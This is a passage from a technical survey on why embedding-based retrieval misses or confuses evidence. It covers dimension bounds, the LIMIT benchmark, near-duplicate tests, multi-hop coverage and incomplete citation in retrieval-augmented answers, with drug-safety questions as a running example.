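The bound is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. For k = 2, the largest possible margin is about 0.35. At that margin, the formula requires at least 6 dimensions for all pairs of 46 documents and at least 16 for all pairs of 50,000, while ordinary embeddings have 768 or more. Bangachev and colleagues sharpened the result in May 2026 by proving that a dimension on the order of k × log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for the best margin. They see this logarithmic growth in n as an explanation of why embeddings with about 1,000 numbers work on billions of documents. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that a lack of geometric capacity is not the obstacle.

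Weller and colleagues also ran a best-case experiment, in which they optimised the query and document vectors directly on the test instead of computing them from text. Each pair of documents had to be retrievable by some query, and they added documents until the optimisation no longer found a perfect solution. The optimisation first failed at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 36 with 10 dimensions, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. Extending the fitted curve, they estimated a limit of 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

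Those estimates need caution because they extrapolate to 4,096 dimensions from a curve fitted on at most 45. The experiment also tests only what one training method can find, and better solutions may exist. With five dimensions, that method failed at 14 documents, although the polynomial above works for any number of documents. Bangachev and colleagues found that a different measure of error, the sigmoid loss, succeeds with far fewer dimensions than the InfoNCE loss that Weller and colleagues used.

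### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short invented profiles. Each profile lists just under 50 things a person likes, and each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Exactly two profiles answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 profiles, and nearly every pair of these is the answer to some query. A second version of the collection contains only those 46 profiles.

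The table gives recall in per cent for some of the models tested. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which keeps a separate embedding for each word or word fragment. It scores a passage by finding the best match in the passage for each fragment of the query and adding up the scores of these matches.

| Retriever | Recall at 2, all 50,000 | Recall at 10, all 50,000 | Recall at 100, all 50,000 | Recall at 2, only the 46 | Recall at 10, only the 46 |
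|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding (single vector) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 52.3 |
| Gemini Embedding (single vector) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| GritLM 7B (single vector) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 75.4 |
| Promptriever 8B (single vector) | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 90.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 97.6 |
| BM25 (keyword) | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

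These leading models of 2025 did very poorly on a task that a word search nearly solves. *Latent Terms* (May 2026) found the same ranking, with BM25 first, multi-vector models close behind and single-vector models "completely collapsing".

The toy geometry suggests that multi-vector models may do better because they don't have to represent the name and the topic in the same vector. If a question had only two fragments, "X" and "pregnancy", the warning about Y would match only "pregnancy" and get half the right passage's score, instead of the 81% it gets with a single vector.

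Weller and colleagues attribute the failures largely to the number of combinations, and they have some evidence for this. When they rebuilt the dataset with fewer overlapping pairs, E5-Mistral's recall at 100 was about 40%, compared with less than 10% on the standard version. Scores also rose with embedding dimension.

But the results in the table are hard to explain by combinations alone. In both versions of LIMIT, the correct answers are the same pairs from the same 46 profiles, yet Promptriever's recall at 10 is 90% in the smaller version and 7% in the larger one. The only difference is that the larger version includes another 49,954 profiles, none of which is relevant to any query.

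As a collection grows, more irrelevant documents happen to score above the right one, which S and colleagues describe as "drowning in documents". The scores of irrelevant documents roughly follow a bell curve. If the right document scores four standard deviations above their average, about 3 in 100,000 of them will still score higher. A set of 46 irrelevant documents will almost never contain one that does, but a set of 50,000 will contain one or two, and a set of a million will contain about 32, enough to push the right document out of the top ten. When S and colleagues added a million passages from a web-search collection to SciFact, a small collection of scientific abstracts, single-vector recall at 10 fell by roughly 20%.

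LIMIT's profiles are especially easy for a retriever to miss because each one lists many unrelated items. If an embedding weights 48 unrelated items equally, its cosine similarity with a query about one of them is only 1/√48, or about 0.14. A safety notice that lists dozens of drugs would be easy to miss for the same reason.

Another possible cause is that long lists of unrelated likes are rare in training text. Weller and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model on similar data that did not use the test's items, and recall at 10 rose only from near zero to 2.8%. In March 2026, S and colleagues trained a different model (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B) on some of LIMIT's own queries, tested it on the rest, and got a much larger gain, from about 1% to 40%.

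That gain may partly reflect a shortcut. The fine-tuned model's recall at 50 was 100%, and it could have achieved this by learning the 46 profiles that are ever an answer and returning them every time. In random order, those 46 would give a recall at 10 of about 22%. Training on a separate variant, Fresh LIMIT, produced a similar recall at 10 without the perfect recall at 50, so the shortcut can't explain the whole gain. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a standard web-search test, from 63% to 38%.

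The most recent scores are less encouraging for single vectors. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (October 2026) fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-Embedding-4B on part of LIMIT. It learned the training queries perfectly, but on the remaining queries it found 6.8% of the answers in its top two, compared with 4.3% for random guessing among the 46 documents. A fine-tuned GTE-ModernColBERT, which is a multi-vector model, found 99.8%.

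Weller and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only single-vector models and has no result for systems that may make some mistakes, as every working system does. They also say that it can't predict which kinds of combination will fail, and that they chose LIMIT's dense pattern by intuition, without proving it is the hardest.

### Questions with several conditions

Small single vectors cannot represent some patterns. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, consider queries that combine several conditions, each of which a document can meet in more than one way. For example, a query might ask for a medicine that is an antibiotic or an antiviral, and comes as a tablet or a syrup. They prove that for some such queries the dimension of single-vector embeddings must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while the size of multi-vector embeddings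 grows only as a power of that number. This doesn't conflict with the 2k + 1 result, because such a query can have an enormous number of relevant documents, and therefore an enormous k. Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, had proved a related result about reproducing the exact scores of multi-vector models. Agarwal and colleagues show that the hard case in Jayaram's proof becomes easy for single vectors if only the order of the documents matters.

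The construction in the proof is far larger than any real collection. With just two conditions, each document has more than 770 million yes-or-no attributes. The ANDOR test set gives more practical evidence, using 50,000 invented shopping products and queries of the same form as those in the proof. In August 2026, multi-vector models did 2 to 10 times as well on it as single-vector models before fine-tuning, and up to about 2.5 times as well after. The gap remained even in Jina Embeddings v4, which is trained to produce both kinds of embedding together, so a difference in training is unlikely to explain it.

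### One query vector, two targets

Retrieval can miss evidence even for an ordinary comparison question. Suppose a patient asks whether drug A or drug B is safer in pregnancy, and the system turns the question into one embedding. The embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the needed passage about A and 0.6 with the one about B. If ten other passages about A also score above 0.6, eleven passages about A rank ahead of the one about B, so the top ten leaves it out.

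When two passages have nothing in common, so that their cosine is 0, the squares of their cosines with any query add up to at most 1. A query that scores 0.8 with A's passage can therefore score at most 0.6 with B's, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Competing passages can outscore B's without being near-copies of A's. For a query with these two scores, a passage whose cosine with B's is 0 scores above 0.6 if its cosine with A's is more than 0.75, which allows an angle of up to 41 degrees.

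An evenly balanced query would score about 0.71 with both passages, which helps only if few other passages score higher. In practice, pregnancy warnings share a topic, so a query close to the warnings for two drugs is also close to the warnings for every other drug. In the toy geometry, a query that names both A and B scores 0.944 with each of their warnings and 0.81 with all the rest. With four drugs in the question, the right warnings score 0.905. Each additional name shrinks the lead, so differences in wording can more easily push a wrong warning ahead of a right one.

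A larger k would make room for B, but it would also lengthen the prompt and add more look-alikes. Tests are again needed to measure how much evidence real retrievers lose this way.

### The odds of finding everything

Suppose a question needs m passages and the search finds each with probability r. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the probability of finding the first two is r × r, and each further passage multiplies the result by r again:

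P(full coverage) = rᵐ

| Chance of finding each passage | 1 needed | 2 needed | 4 needed | 8 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

If a search finds each relevant passage independently with probability 0.9, it will miss at least one passage for about a third of the questions that need four. To find all four for 90% of those questions, it would have to find each passage with probability 0.974. If some passages are harder to find than others, the probability of finding them all is the product of their separate probabilities, and it can never exceed the probability of finding the hardest one.

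For a chain of searches, the second probability has to be the chance of success given that the first search succeeded.

Retrieval failures are rarely independent, and correlation between them can raise or lower full coverage. With four needed passages and r = 0.9, full coverage can range from 0.60, if no question loses more than one passage, to 0.90, if the search always finds all four or none. Assuming independence gives 0.66, which is close to the bottom of this range.

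Failures tend to coincide when some questions are harder than others. If r is 1 for half of the questions and 0.8 for the other half, average recall is still 0.9, but full coverage is (1 + 0.41) / 2, or about 0.70. Failures also tend to coincide when the encoder represents a drug name badly and all the needed passages are about that drug. Full coverage is then higher than the formula predicts, but the misses are concentrated in a few questions where the system finds almost nothing.

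Competition for places in the top-k has the opposite effect. In the comparison of drugs A and B, passages about A fill places that B's passage could have taken, so finding one drug's passage makes missing the other drug's passage more likely. In the extreme case, each search finds exactly one of the two passages, and each passage has a 50% chance of being found. If the two retrievals were independent, 25% of questions would have full coverage, but in this case none do.

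The value of r also has to be measured on questions that need the same number of passages as the questions it is applied to. A retriever may find 90% of passages when each question needs only one, but a much smaller share when one query vector has to retrieve four. Raising 0.9 to the fourth power would then overestimate the chance of finding all four.

### How often real questions meet these limits

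None of these results shows how common such questions are. The toy examples depend on chosen numbers, and a proof that some set of documents is unreachable doesn't show that anybody will ask for it.

Different queries' sets of relevant documents overlap much less in standard test sets than in LIMIT. To measure this, Weller and colleagues added up the overlap between each query's set and every other query's set. The average total per query was 28.5 for LIMIT, 0.6 for a test set of detailed search instructions, 0.1 for the multi-hop test set HotpotQA, and zero for Natural Questions, which consists of ordinary search queries.

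Weller and colleagues reply that test sets sample only a tiny part of what people could ask. QUEST, for example, has 3,357 queries over 325,000 documents, usually with about 20 relevant documents per query. There are 7.1 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents, and users could in principle request a great many of them by combining conditions with "and" and "or". They are right about what is possible, but nearly all of those sets answer no question that anyone would have reason to ask.

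Dense overlap can still arise in ordinary use. If patients may compare any two of 1,000 drugs, every pair of notices answers some question. This is LIMIT's pattern on a larger scale. The margin formula requires only about 10 dimensions for it, so the theory easily allows an embedding model to succeed.

For 20 existing datasets, Wikum and colleagues kept the document embeddings fixed and used the right answers to compute the best query vector they could find for each question. On nearly all of the datasets, these vectors reached a recall of at least 95%, even with DistilBERT, a small and old encoder. The models' own query vectors rarely reached 50% and were often below 25%. The high recall of the computed vectors is partly expected, because a question that needs only one passage can use that passage's own vector as a perfect query. Wikum and colleagues also warn that better fine-tuning might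 narrow the gap. But on these datasets, the main problem was turning the question into the right vector, and a larger dimension alone would not solve that.

They add a theorem about why this might be hard. In a contrived task, a small network can produce perfect query vectors, but any method that learns only from averages over the training data needs exponentially many steps to do better than chance. Under certain conditions, this includes common forms of neural-network training. A simple algebraic method that looks at individual examples solves the task quickly.

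To estimate how often people run into these limits, researchers would need a representative sample of real questions with every needed passage marked. Few collections are marked this way, because someone has to check each question against many passages.

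## Tests of whether retrievers tell similar items apart

Testing whether a retriever confuses similar items is easier than testing whether it finds everything relevant, because a test for confusion needs only one correct passage per question. Researchers have built tests for confusion from trivia, photo captions, drug trials and scientific papers.

### Rare names

In 2021, embedding search had recently overtaken keyword search on popular question-answering tests. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) showed that keyword search did better on very simple questions. The paper's test set, EntityQuestions, uses fixed templates to turn 24 kinds of fact from Wikidata, a public database, into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", with up to 1,000 questions of each kind.

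The main embedding model was DPR, an early retriever trained on the search queries in Natural Questions. DPR and BM25 searched the same Wikipedia passages. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer.

| Questions | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1 | 64.4 |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7 | 72.0 |
| Who is [name] married to? | 35.6 | 89.7 |
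| Where was [name] born? | 25.4 | 75.3 |
| Which country is [name] located in? | 64.2 | 61.5 |

DPR's top two passages for "Who was Veep created by?", a question about an American television comedy, were both about Beep the Meep, an alien in a Doctor Who comic strip. For "Where was Mason Proper founded?", a question about a rock band, it returned passages on the statesman George Mason and the history of Freemasonry.

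Sciavolino and colleagues grouped entities by how many Wikipedia links point to them. DPR did well on the most common entities, but its accuracy fell quickly for rarer ones, while BM25's results depended much less on how common the entity was. The scoring probably understates how often DPR found the wrong entity, because any passage containing the answer counts as correct. If the question is which country a Norwegian town is in, a passage about a different Norwegian town would count, which may be why DPR kept up with BM25 on that type of question.

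After training on up to 8,000 birthplace facts, DPR's score on birthplace questions rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, although the names in the training and test questions had no words in common. Training only the passage encoder achieved nearly all of this (72.8%), while training only the question encoder reached 45.4%. Sciavolino and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem lies in the passage embeddings, which were bunched together for birthplace questions before training. Wikum and colleagues later found that good query vectors usually exist for fixed document embeddings, so training may instead have failed to find them. The birthplace training also lowered DPR's score on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

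DPR is old, and newer embedding models can do much better on names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested the matching of variant names in October 2026. An embedding search can connect "OKC" with "Oklahoma City", but it may miss "Montgomery" when someone types "Montegomery", which a search for shared letter sequences finds easily. On average, accuracy was the same with 60 candidates from an embedding search alone as with 30 from each kind of search. However, the embedding search alone missed more short names, and accuracy fell by about a point on place names given without a country or region. This loss is small, but the task is also easier for embeddings because a bare name has no surrounding text whose topic could outweigh it.

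*CliniQ* (2025), a test on hospital records, is closer to the patient's question about drug X. When a query named a drug and the search covered many patients' notes, BM25 ranked relevant notes higher than every embedding model and a combination of BM25 and embeddings did. The combination found more of the relevant notes overall.

The test's definition of relevance favored BM25, though. For most drug queries, a note counted as relevant if it contained the drug's name exactly as the query spelled it, which is what a keyword search looks for. A note that used a brand name would not count as relevant to a query for the generic name. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether retrievers can connect a drug's brand and generic names, and no evidence about whether they can tell apart two drugs with similar names.

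### Fine detail and overall meaning

*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (June 2025) tested whether newer embedding models capture everything a short text mentions. Its test set, CapRetrieval, has 3,024 captions of pictures from people's phones and 404 short queries, in Chinese with an English translation. GPT-4o wrote the captions, and people reviewed them. Two annotators labelled every query against every caption, so few correct matches should have gone unmarked.

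The score is nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results. A perfect order scores 100. On the Chinese version, BM25 scored 66.5 and the embedding models scored between 76.3 and 86.6. People scored 97.8 on a tenth of the test. Larger models did not always do better, as the smallest model in the GTE family beat one about 15 times its size. On the English version, the best embedding model scored 83.4, but one from the BGE family scored 61.9, below BM25's 69.6.

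For the query "watermelon", that BGE model gave a cosine similarity of 0.60 to a caption about a basket of fruit with lettuce, kiwis and cherry tomatoes, but 0.55 to a caption about a tricycle loaded with watermelons. The second caption is also about a vehicle and a shop front, which may have lowered its score, as with the mixed notice on drug X in the toy geometry. For "purple flower", BGE's Chinese model scored a picture of purple butterflies at 0.57 but a lavender field at 0.37.

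Keyword search (BM25) kept its advantage on queries that just named a single object, person, place or concept. A small BGE model did better than it on 28% of these queries and worse on 40%. On queries that described a scene with several conditions, the BGE model did better on 73% and worse on 7%.

The researchers then trained the small BGE model on other captions, using a language model to write the training queries. One set of queries summarised each caption, and another listed its keywords.

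| Training queries | Photo captions | Product titles | Video titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 78.9 | 64.6 | 69.9 |
| Summaries | 84.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Keywords | 88.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Both | 91.8 | 60.2 | 65.2 |

Keyword training made the model better at finding details but worse at weighting them by importance. In a search for the Chinese edition of season 2 of the television show *Alone*, it could give too much weight to "season 2" or "Chinese" and too little to the show's name. The researchers call this the granularity dilemma. It is a problem for drug searches because the drug's name must match, and making an encoder sensitive to every word does not train it to prioritize the name.

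The size of the trade-off is uncertain because the labels for the product and video tests came from users' clicks, which the researchers note can leave many relevant results unmarked. A model that found more of these unmarked results would score lower.

*Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, August 2025) tested 12 models on passages that differ in a single fact. Nine were retrievers and three were rerankers, all adapted from general language models. Each question in the test, called FACTOR, has an opening text and four possible continuations. One continuation is correct, and the other three each contain one small error. In one example about Britain's Telegraph Act, the correct continuation mentions a "Telegraph Bill" and a false one mentions a "Wireless Bill".

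The retrievers chose the continuation whose embedding was most similar to that of the opening text. Their accuracy was typically 25% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. The original language models, which chose the continuation they assigned the highest probability, typically scored 60% to 70%. Some rerankers did better than the retrievers, but all scored lower than their original models.

Wu and colleagues conclude that training a model for retrieval erodes its factual knowledge. Their comparison with the original models doesn't quite establish this, because the original models were doing the task they were trained for, predicting text, and the retrievers were not. Retrieval also doesn't require judging whether a statement is true, only finding the passage relevant to the question. Even without the comparison, the near-chance scores suggest that changing one detail moves an embedding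 too little, or in too inconsistent a direction, for the ranking to reflect it.

Wu and colleagues' follow-up test is weaker evidence. They asked GPT-4.1 to reword the correct continuations to resemble the opening text as little as possible, and retested one retriever and one reranker on the questions each had previously got right. Accuracy fell to about 30%, which they take as proof that the models rely on surface similarity. But the retriever had originally picked the correct continuation from four options only 33% of the time, so many of its correct answers were luck, and almost any change would have brought its accuracy back to roughly that level.

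*Facts as First Class Objects* (March 2026) found a similar result with medical statements. It used 40 documents in ten groups of near-copies. A typical example has a 2019 phase 1 trial, a 2020 phase 2 trial and a 2021 phase 3 trial of the cancer drug erlotinib, each reporting a different potency. The average cosine similarity within a group was 0.977. An embedding search ranked the right document first 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from picking at random within a group of four. The test is tiny and deliberately hard. In the example, the search is also confusing different trials of the same drug. A potency figure from the wrong trial would still be false grounding for anyone who asked about a particular trial.

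Direct measurements of ranking are harder to find for company filings and product versions. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025) attributes retrieval errors on American company filings to the boilerplate and table layouts that the filings share. For successive versions of a document, *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites an accuracy of 90% for the version-tracking system in *VersionRAG* (2025), compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. The 32-point gap suggests that versions are a serious problem, but the scores are for final answers, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from ranking.

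### Finding the weak spots in advance

All these tests start from questions. *With Argus Eyes* (February 2026) starts from entities and estimates how often a retriever would find each one. Its Retrieval Probability Score for an entity x is

RPS at k = (related entities whose query puts x in the top-k) / (all related entities tested)

One test uses pairs of entities that Wikidata links, such as a church and Romanesque architecture. The query is the opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Romanesque architecture, and the retriever must rank the church's opening paragraph in the top 50 of 800 candidates. The other 799 describe random entities with no direct Wikidata link to the query. A random ranking would succeed 6.25% of the time. Contriever, an older retriever, averaged about 11% over a large random sample of entities. ReasonIR-8B, a newer and much larger one, did considerably better.

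A low score suggests omission more than false grounding, because the competing items are random rather than similar to the correct one. Some of the failures may not be retrieval errors, since a database link between two things doesn't make the opening paragraph on one a sensible result for the other.

The researchers trained a small model for each of eight retrievers to predict an entity's score from its embedding. The predictions had correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 with the measured scores. When the task was to sort entities into low, middle and high bands, the models classified 66% to 80% correctly. Contriever had the highest figure, but when each band was given equal weight, its model correctly identified an average of only 50% of the entities in a band. This is probably because most of Contriever's entities are in the low band, so a model can get high overall accuracy by usually predicting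 "low".

The repair uses these predictions before anyone asks a question. A program finds the names in each document and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3. It then searches a collection of Wikipedia introductions by keyword for each flagged name and takes the top two results. In the simpler version, it adds copies of the document to the index, each with one of these introductions attached. Across the eight retrievers, this raised average nDCG on three retrieval benchmarks, by 3.4 points on BRIGHT, 6.8 on ImpliRet and 1.7 on RAR-b.

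This works only if the added text is relevant. With the retriever BGE-M3 on ImpliRet, attaching random Wikipedia text raised the score only from 21.1 to 21.7. Adding background on randomly chosen names raised it to 23.1, while adding background on the flagged names raised it to 36.2.

It is less clear how much the risk score contributes. The paper contains two different results for expanding every name, 31.4 and 33.5, both well above the starting point. The flags were also not very selective. For BGE-M3, they covered 77% of the names in ImpliRet and 95% of those in BRIGHT.

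The repair could also make false grounding more likely. An entity normally has one Wikipedia introduction, so when the program takes two for each name, the second is usually about something else, possibly a namesake. The retriever could then return a copy of the document with the wrong introduction attached for questions about that other entity.

Oh and Kim (2026), in *REPAIR*, published in September, look for confusion between rare scientific concepts in the retriever's own scores. For each training question they calculate a margin:

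margin = (score of the right document) − (highest score of any other document)

A small or negative margin means that something else scores about as high as the right document, or higher. Oh and Kim take the 40% of questions with the smallest margins and look for the concepts behind the confusion:

confusion score = (high-ranking wrong documents that mention the concept) / (right documents that mention it)

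A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A chemical that appears in 30 high-ranking wrong documents and 2 right ones scores 15. The method then generates questions about such concepts, checks them against scientific databases, and trains the retriever to rank a real matching paper above the wrong one most easily mistaken for it. It runs this cycle twice.

The database check guards against training pairs that would teach an encoder to match a question to evidence about the wrong item. In one synthetic pair that Oh and Kim show from an earlier method, the question is about the protein BCL1, but the supposedly correct document is about BCL2. An encoder trained on many such pairs would learn to treat the two proteins as interchangeable.

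Two cycles raised the average score of the largest REPAIR model (7 billion parameters) from 55.9 to 62.3 out of 100 on four scientific search tests and one test of sentence similarity. The best competitor scored 61.0. Oh and Kim attribute the gain to better separation of rare concepts, but these broad tests don't measure that on its own. Their test on MeSH, a controlled vocabulary of medical terms, measures this more directly, because a retriever must match a term to its entry and closely related entries are likely wrong answers. The largest REPAIR model ranked the right entry first 51.0% of the time, against 49.8% for its nearest competitor, and in the top five 78.2% of the time. For about 27% of the queries, the right entry was in the top five but below a wrong one.

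Their published training examples also don't show a retriever learning to tell similar items apart. One example pairs a question about how devices made of the plastic poly(dl-lactic acid) break down in water with a wrong document about lactic acid in zinc batteries. The right and wrong documents involve related chemicals but differ completely in topic, which is the reverse of the problem with drugs X and Y. Like hard negatives that share only a drug's name, such examples could even teach the encoder to rely less on names.

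### What a larger collection does to the score

Adding irrelevant passages to a collection lowers a retriever's score, as S and colleagues found with SciFact. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (June 2026) traced this effect using 143 questions from the multi-hop test set HotpotQA. Each question had one target passage containing the answer. Julka placed it among nine others, then gradually added more, up to the full collection of 2,489 passages. The questions, targets and encoder (all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, older model) stayed the same.

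| Passages to choose from | Target ranked first | Target in top 5 | Target in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| 100 | 56% | 69% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 56% | 61% |
| 2,489 | 27% | 49% | 55% |

The first row is necessarily 100%, because the search returns all ten of the ten passages. Benchmarks often supply each question with a small set of candidates like this, so their scores are very weak evidence of how well a retriever searches a whole collection. The full collection here has only 2,489 passages, and the figures had not levelled off at that size. A hospital or a company may have millions of passages.

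These numbers apply to one weak encoder, and with only 143 questions, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 63%. Some of the misses may be harmless, since another passage could contain the same answer. But HotpotQA questions usually need a second passage, and this test did not require the retriever to find it.

The number of candidates matters less once close look-alikes are among them. SFR-Embedding-Mistral did best on Wu and colleagues' four-option test, choosing the right sentence over three near-copies 33.3% of the time. When they added 996 unrelated continuations from other questions, its accuracy fell to 26.6%. A random choice among 1,000 options would be right only 0.1% of the time, so the retriever must still have been finding the right group of sentences for many questions and then choosing badly within it. Wu and colleagues describe the drop as acute sensitivity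 to the number of distractors, but most of the errors were already present with only the three near-copies.

It is therefore hard to apply a benchmark score to a real system without knowing how many passages there are and how similar they are. A few thousand safety notices in standard wording could be harder to search than a far larger collection of varied articles.

### From a wrong ranking to false grounding

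Most of these scores measure how often the right passage was missing or ranked too low, but not which passages took its place. This matters because some wrong passages are more likely to mislead a language model than others. If the question is about the television show *Veep*, a passage about a comic-strip alien would probably be easy for the model to identify as irrelevant. If the question is about one erlotinib trial, a passage about another would be much harder to identify as wrong, because it has the right drug, the right kind of measurement and a plausible number.

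When a wrong passage ranks first, the right one may still be retrieved below it. A system that passes the top five MeSH entries to the model would include the right one 78% of the time, though often below a wrong one. A ranking test can't measure whether the model then picks the right entry from those it reads.

Ranking scores generally leave out questions with no right passage in the collection, because there is no correct ranking to compare against. CapRetrieval's published scores omit its 27 such queries. These questions, like the ones about safe drugs in Bang and colleagues' audit, carry the greatest risk of false grounding. Researchers could test this directly by asking about a drug twice, once with its notice in the collection and once without, while keeping a similar drug's notice there both times. They would need to record the answers as well as the rankings.

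Julka does trace one confusion through to the final answer. The question was which pharaoh gave his name to the temple in front of the Osireion, and the right answer is Seti I. The system, which searches a graph of linked entities and uses GPT-4o mini, answered Ramesses II, who had a temple nearby, in all five attempts. An ordinary embedding search led to the same mistake. An automated check found that every retrieved passage contradicted the answer. But the graph system's prompt also contains links between entities, which here connected the temple with Ramesses II, so the model may have taken the wrong name from them.

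## Tests of queries that need several pieces of evidence

Tests that require several passages cover some kinds of multi-entity query much better than others. The table gives the number of questions of each kind in samples researchers used in 2025 and 2026.

| Kind of query | Questions in the samples |
|---|---|
| Chain | MuSiQue 1,000; HotpotQA 811; 2WikiMultiHopQA 521, plus 235 that combine a chain with a comparison |
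| Comparison | HotpotQA 189; 2WikiMultiHopQA 244; MultiHop-RAG 21 |
| List | QAMPARI 531; EnterpriseRAG-Bench 20 |
| Fact about a pair | No category in any of these sets |

Chain questions are the best studied, partly because they are easy to produce. MuSiQue builds its questions by joining single-fact questions end to end, whereas someone writing a list question has to find every item on the list.

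### News questions with two to four needed facts

MultiHop-RAG includes comparison questions, questions about timing, and "inference" questions, which describe an entity through clues from several articles and ask for its name. Banerjee and colleagues split the set's 609 news articles into 6,296 passages and searched them with text-embedding-3-large, using the question as the only query. They measured retrieval on all 2,255 answerable questions, then gave a random 50 of these to language models as a pilot.

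| k | Recall, pilot (%) | Full coverage, pilot (%) | Full coverage, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 28 | 19 |
| 25 | 68 | 44 | not reported |
| 50 | 76 | 58 | 57 |
| 100 | 84 | 64 | 71 |
| 200 | 96 | 90 | not reported |

The pilot used only 50 questions, so its figures are rough. The 28% at k = 10 is 14 questions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 42%.

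Retrieval at k = 10 achieved full coverage for only 8% of inference questions in the full set. This is likely because these questions leave out the name that connects the articles, so the retriever can match only the clues.

Coverage improved slowly as k, the number of passages returned, increased. The search had to return 200 passages, about 3% of the collection, to reach full coverage on 90% of the pilot questions. A larger embedding model didn't reliably help. At k = 100, the smaller text-embedding-3-small reached full coverage on 79% of all questions, compared with 71% for the larger model.

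### Is retrieval the bottleneck?

To support the claim in their title, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee and colleagues compared answers from retrieved passages with answers from a prompt that contained every article with a needed fact, plus 20 other articles. The second prompt contained all the needed evidence, so its wrong answers are mostly reading errors. The additional wrong answers with retrieved passages are roughly the errors caused by retrieval. The table gives both as percentages of all questions, for prompts that asked the models to cite their evidence. The first three models answered the 50 pilot questions, and the others answered a sample of 200.

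| Model | Wrong with all needed articles supplied | Additional wrong answers, k = 10 | Additional wrong answers, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14 | 26 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 34 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 34 | 12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 12 | 36 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 13 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 52 | 20 | 20 |

At k = 10, the title's claim is true for the first four models, which lost more answers to search errors than to reading errors. At k = 200, reading errors were more common for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. For the last two models, reading errors were more common at both settings, although the request for citations caused much of this. When those two models had all the articles and only had to answer, they got about 25% wrong.

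The additional errors also measure retrieval imperfectly, because the search had to choose from 609 articles while the other prompt contained fewer than 25, and because retrieved passages lack their surrounding text. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and note that they did not try reranking, keyword search or rewritten queries, which might have found more evidence. Their results therefore support the claim in the paper's title for capable models that use one simple embedding search with a small k, but not as a general rule.

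A model can also answer correctly when the search misses some of the marked evidence. At k = 10, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, although the search had found all the needed facts for only 28%. It was therefore right on at least 32% of the questions without some of the marked evidence. It may have already known the answer, guessed it, or found the fact in an article that the test's makers had not marked.

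Another of their tests removes the mismatch in what the system could search. Each question is about one of eleven research papers, identified by an author's surname or two or three words of the title, and the search covers only those eleven. On 38 answerable questions, five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher (out of 1) when they read all eleven papers than when they read only the three paragraphs the search ranked highest, in the better of two layouts. In the plainer layout, the models abstained on 24% to 40% of these questions, compared with 13% to 18% when they had the full papers. A missed paragraph therefore often led to an unnecessary abstention instead of a wrong answer. However, this is again a test of a very small search, since it returned only three paragraphs (k = 3).

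### Right answers that cite half the evidence

The models also had to cite the lines their answers relied on. When given every needed article, GPT-5 answered 86% of the MultiHop-RAG questions correctly, but it answered correctly and cited all the needed lines for only 28% of them. The figures were 78% and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 82% and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Banerjee and colleagues report that models routinely gave a correct answer while citing only one of two required facts. Someone who checks such a citation will find a relevant passage and may not notice that it supports only half the answer.

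In a test with two facts planted in a long text, one line stated that a character was vegan and another that brandade is a dish made with salted cod. The question was who could not eat brandade. In tests of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the fact about the person 65% of the time and the fact about the food 21% of the time. It may have read a line without citing it, or already known what brandade contains. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash cited each fact at least 95% of the time, so incomplete citation is not common to all models.

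The citation scores for retrieved passages look too high. At k = 4, GPT-5 got both answer and evidence right for 34% of the pilot questions, although the search had found all the needed facts for only 14%. This is probably because a missed fact has no line in the prompt, so the scoring can't require a citation to it. A model could then get full credit for citing the one needed fact in its prompt.

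### How a chain loses a passage

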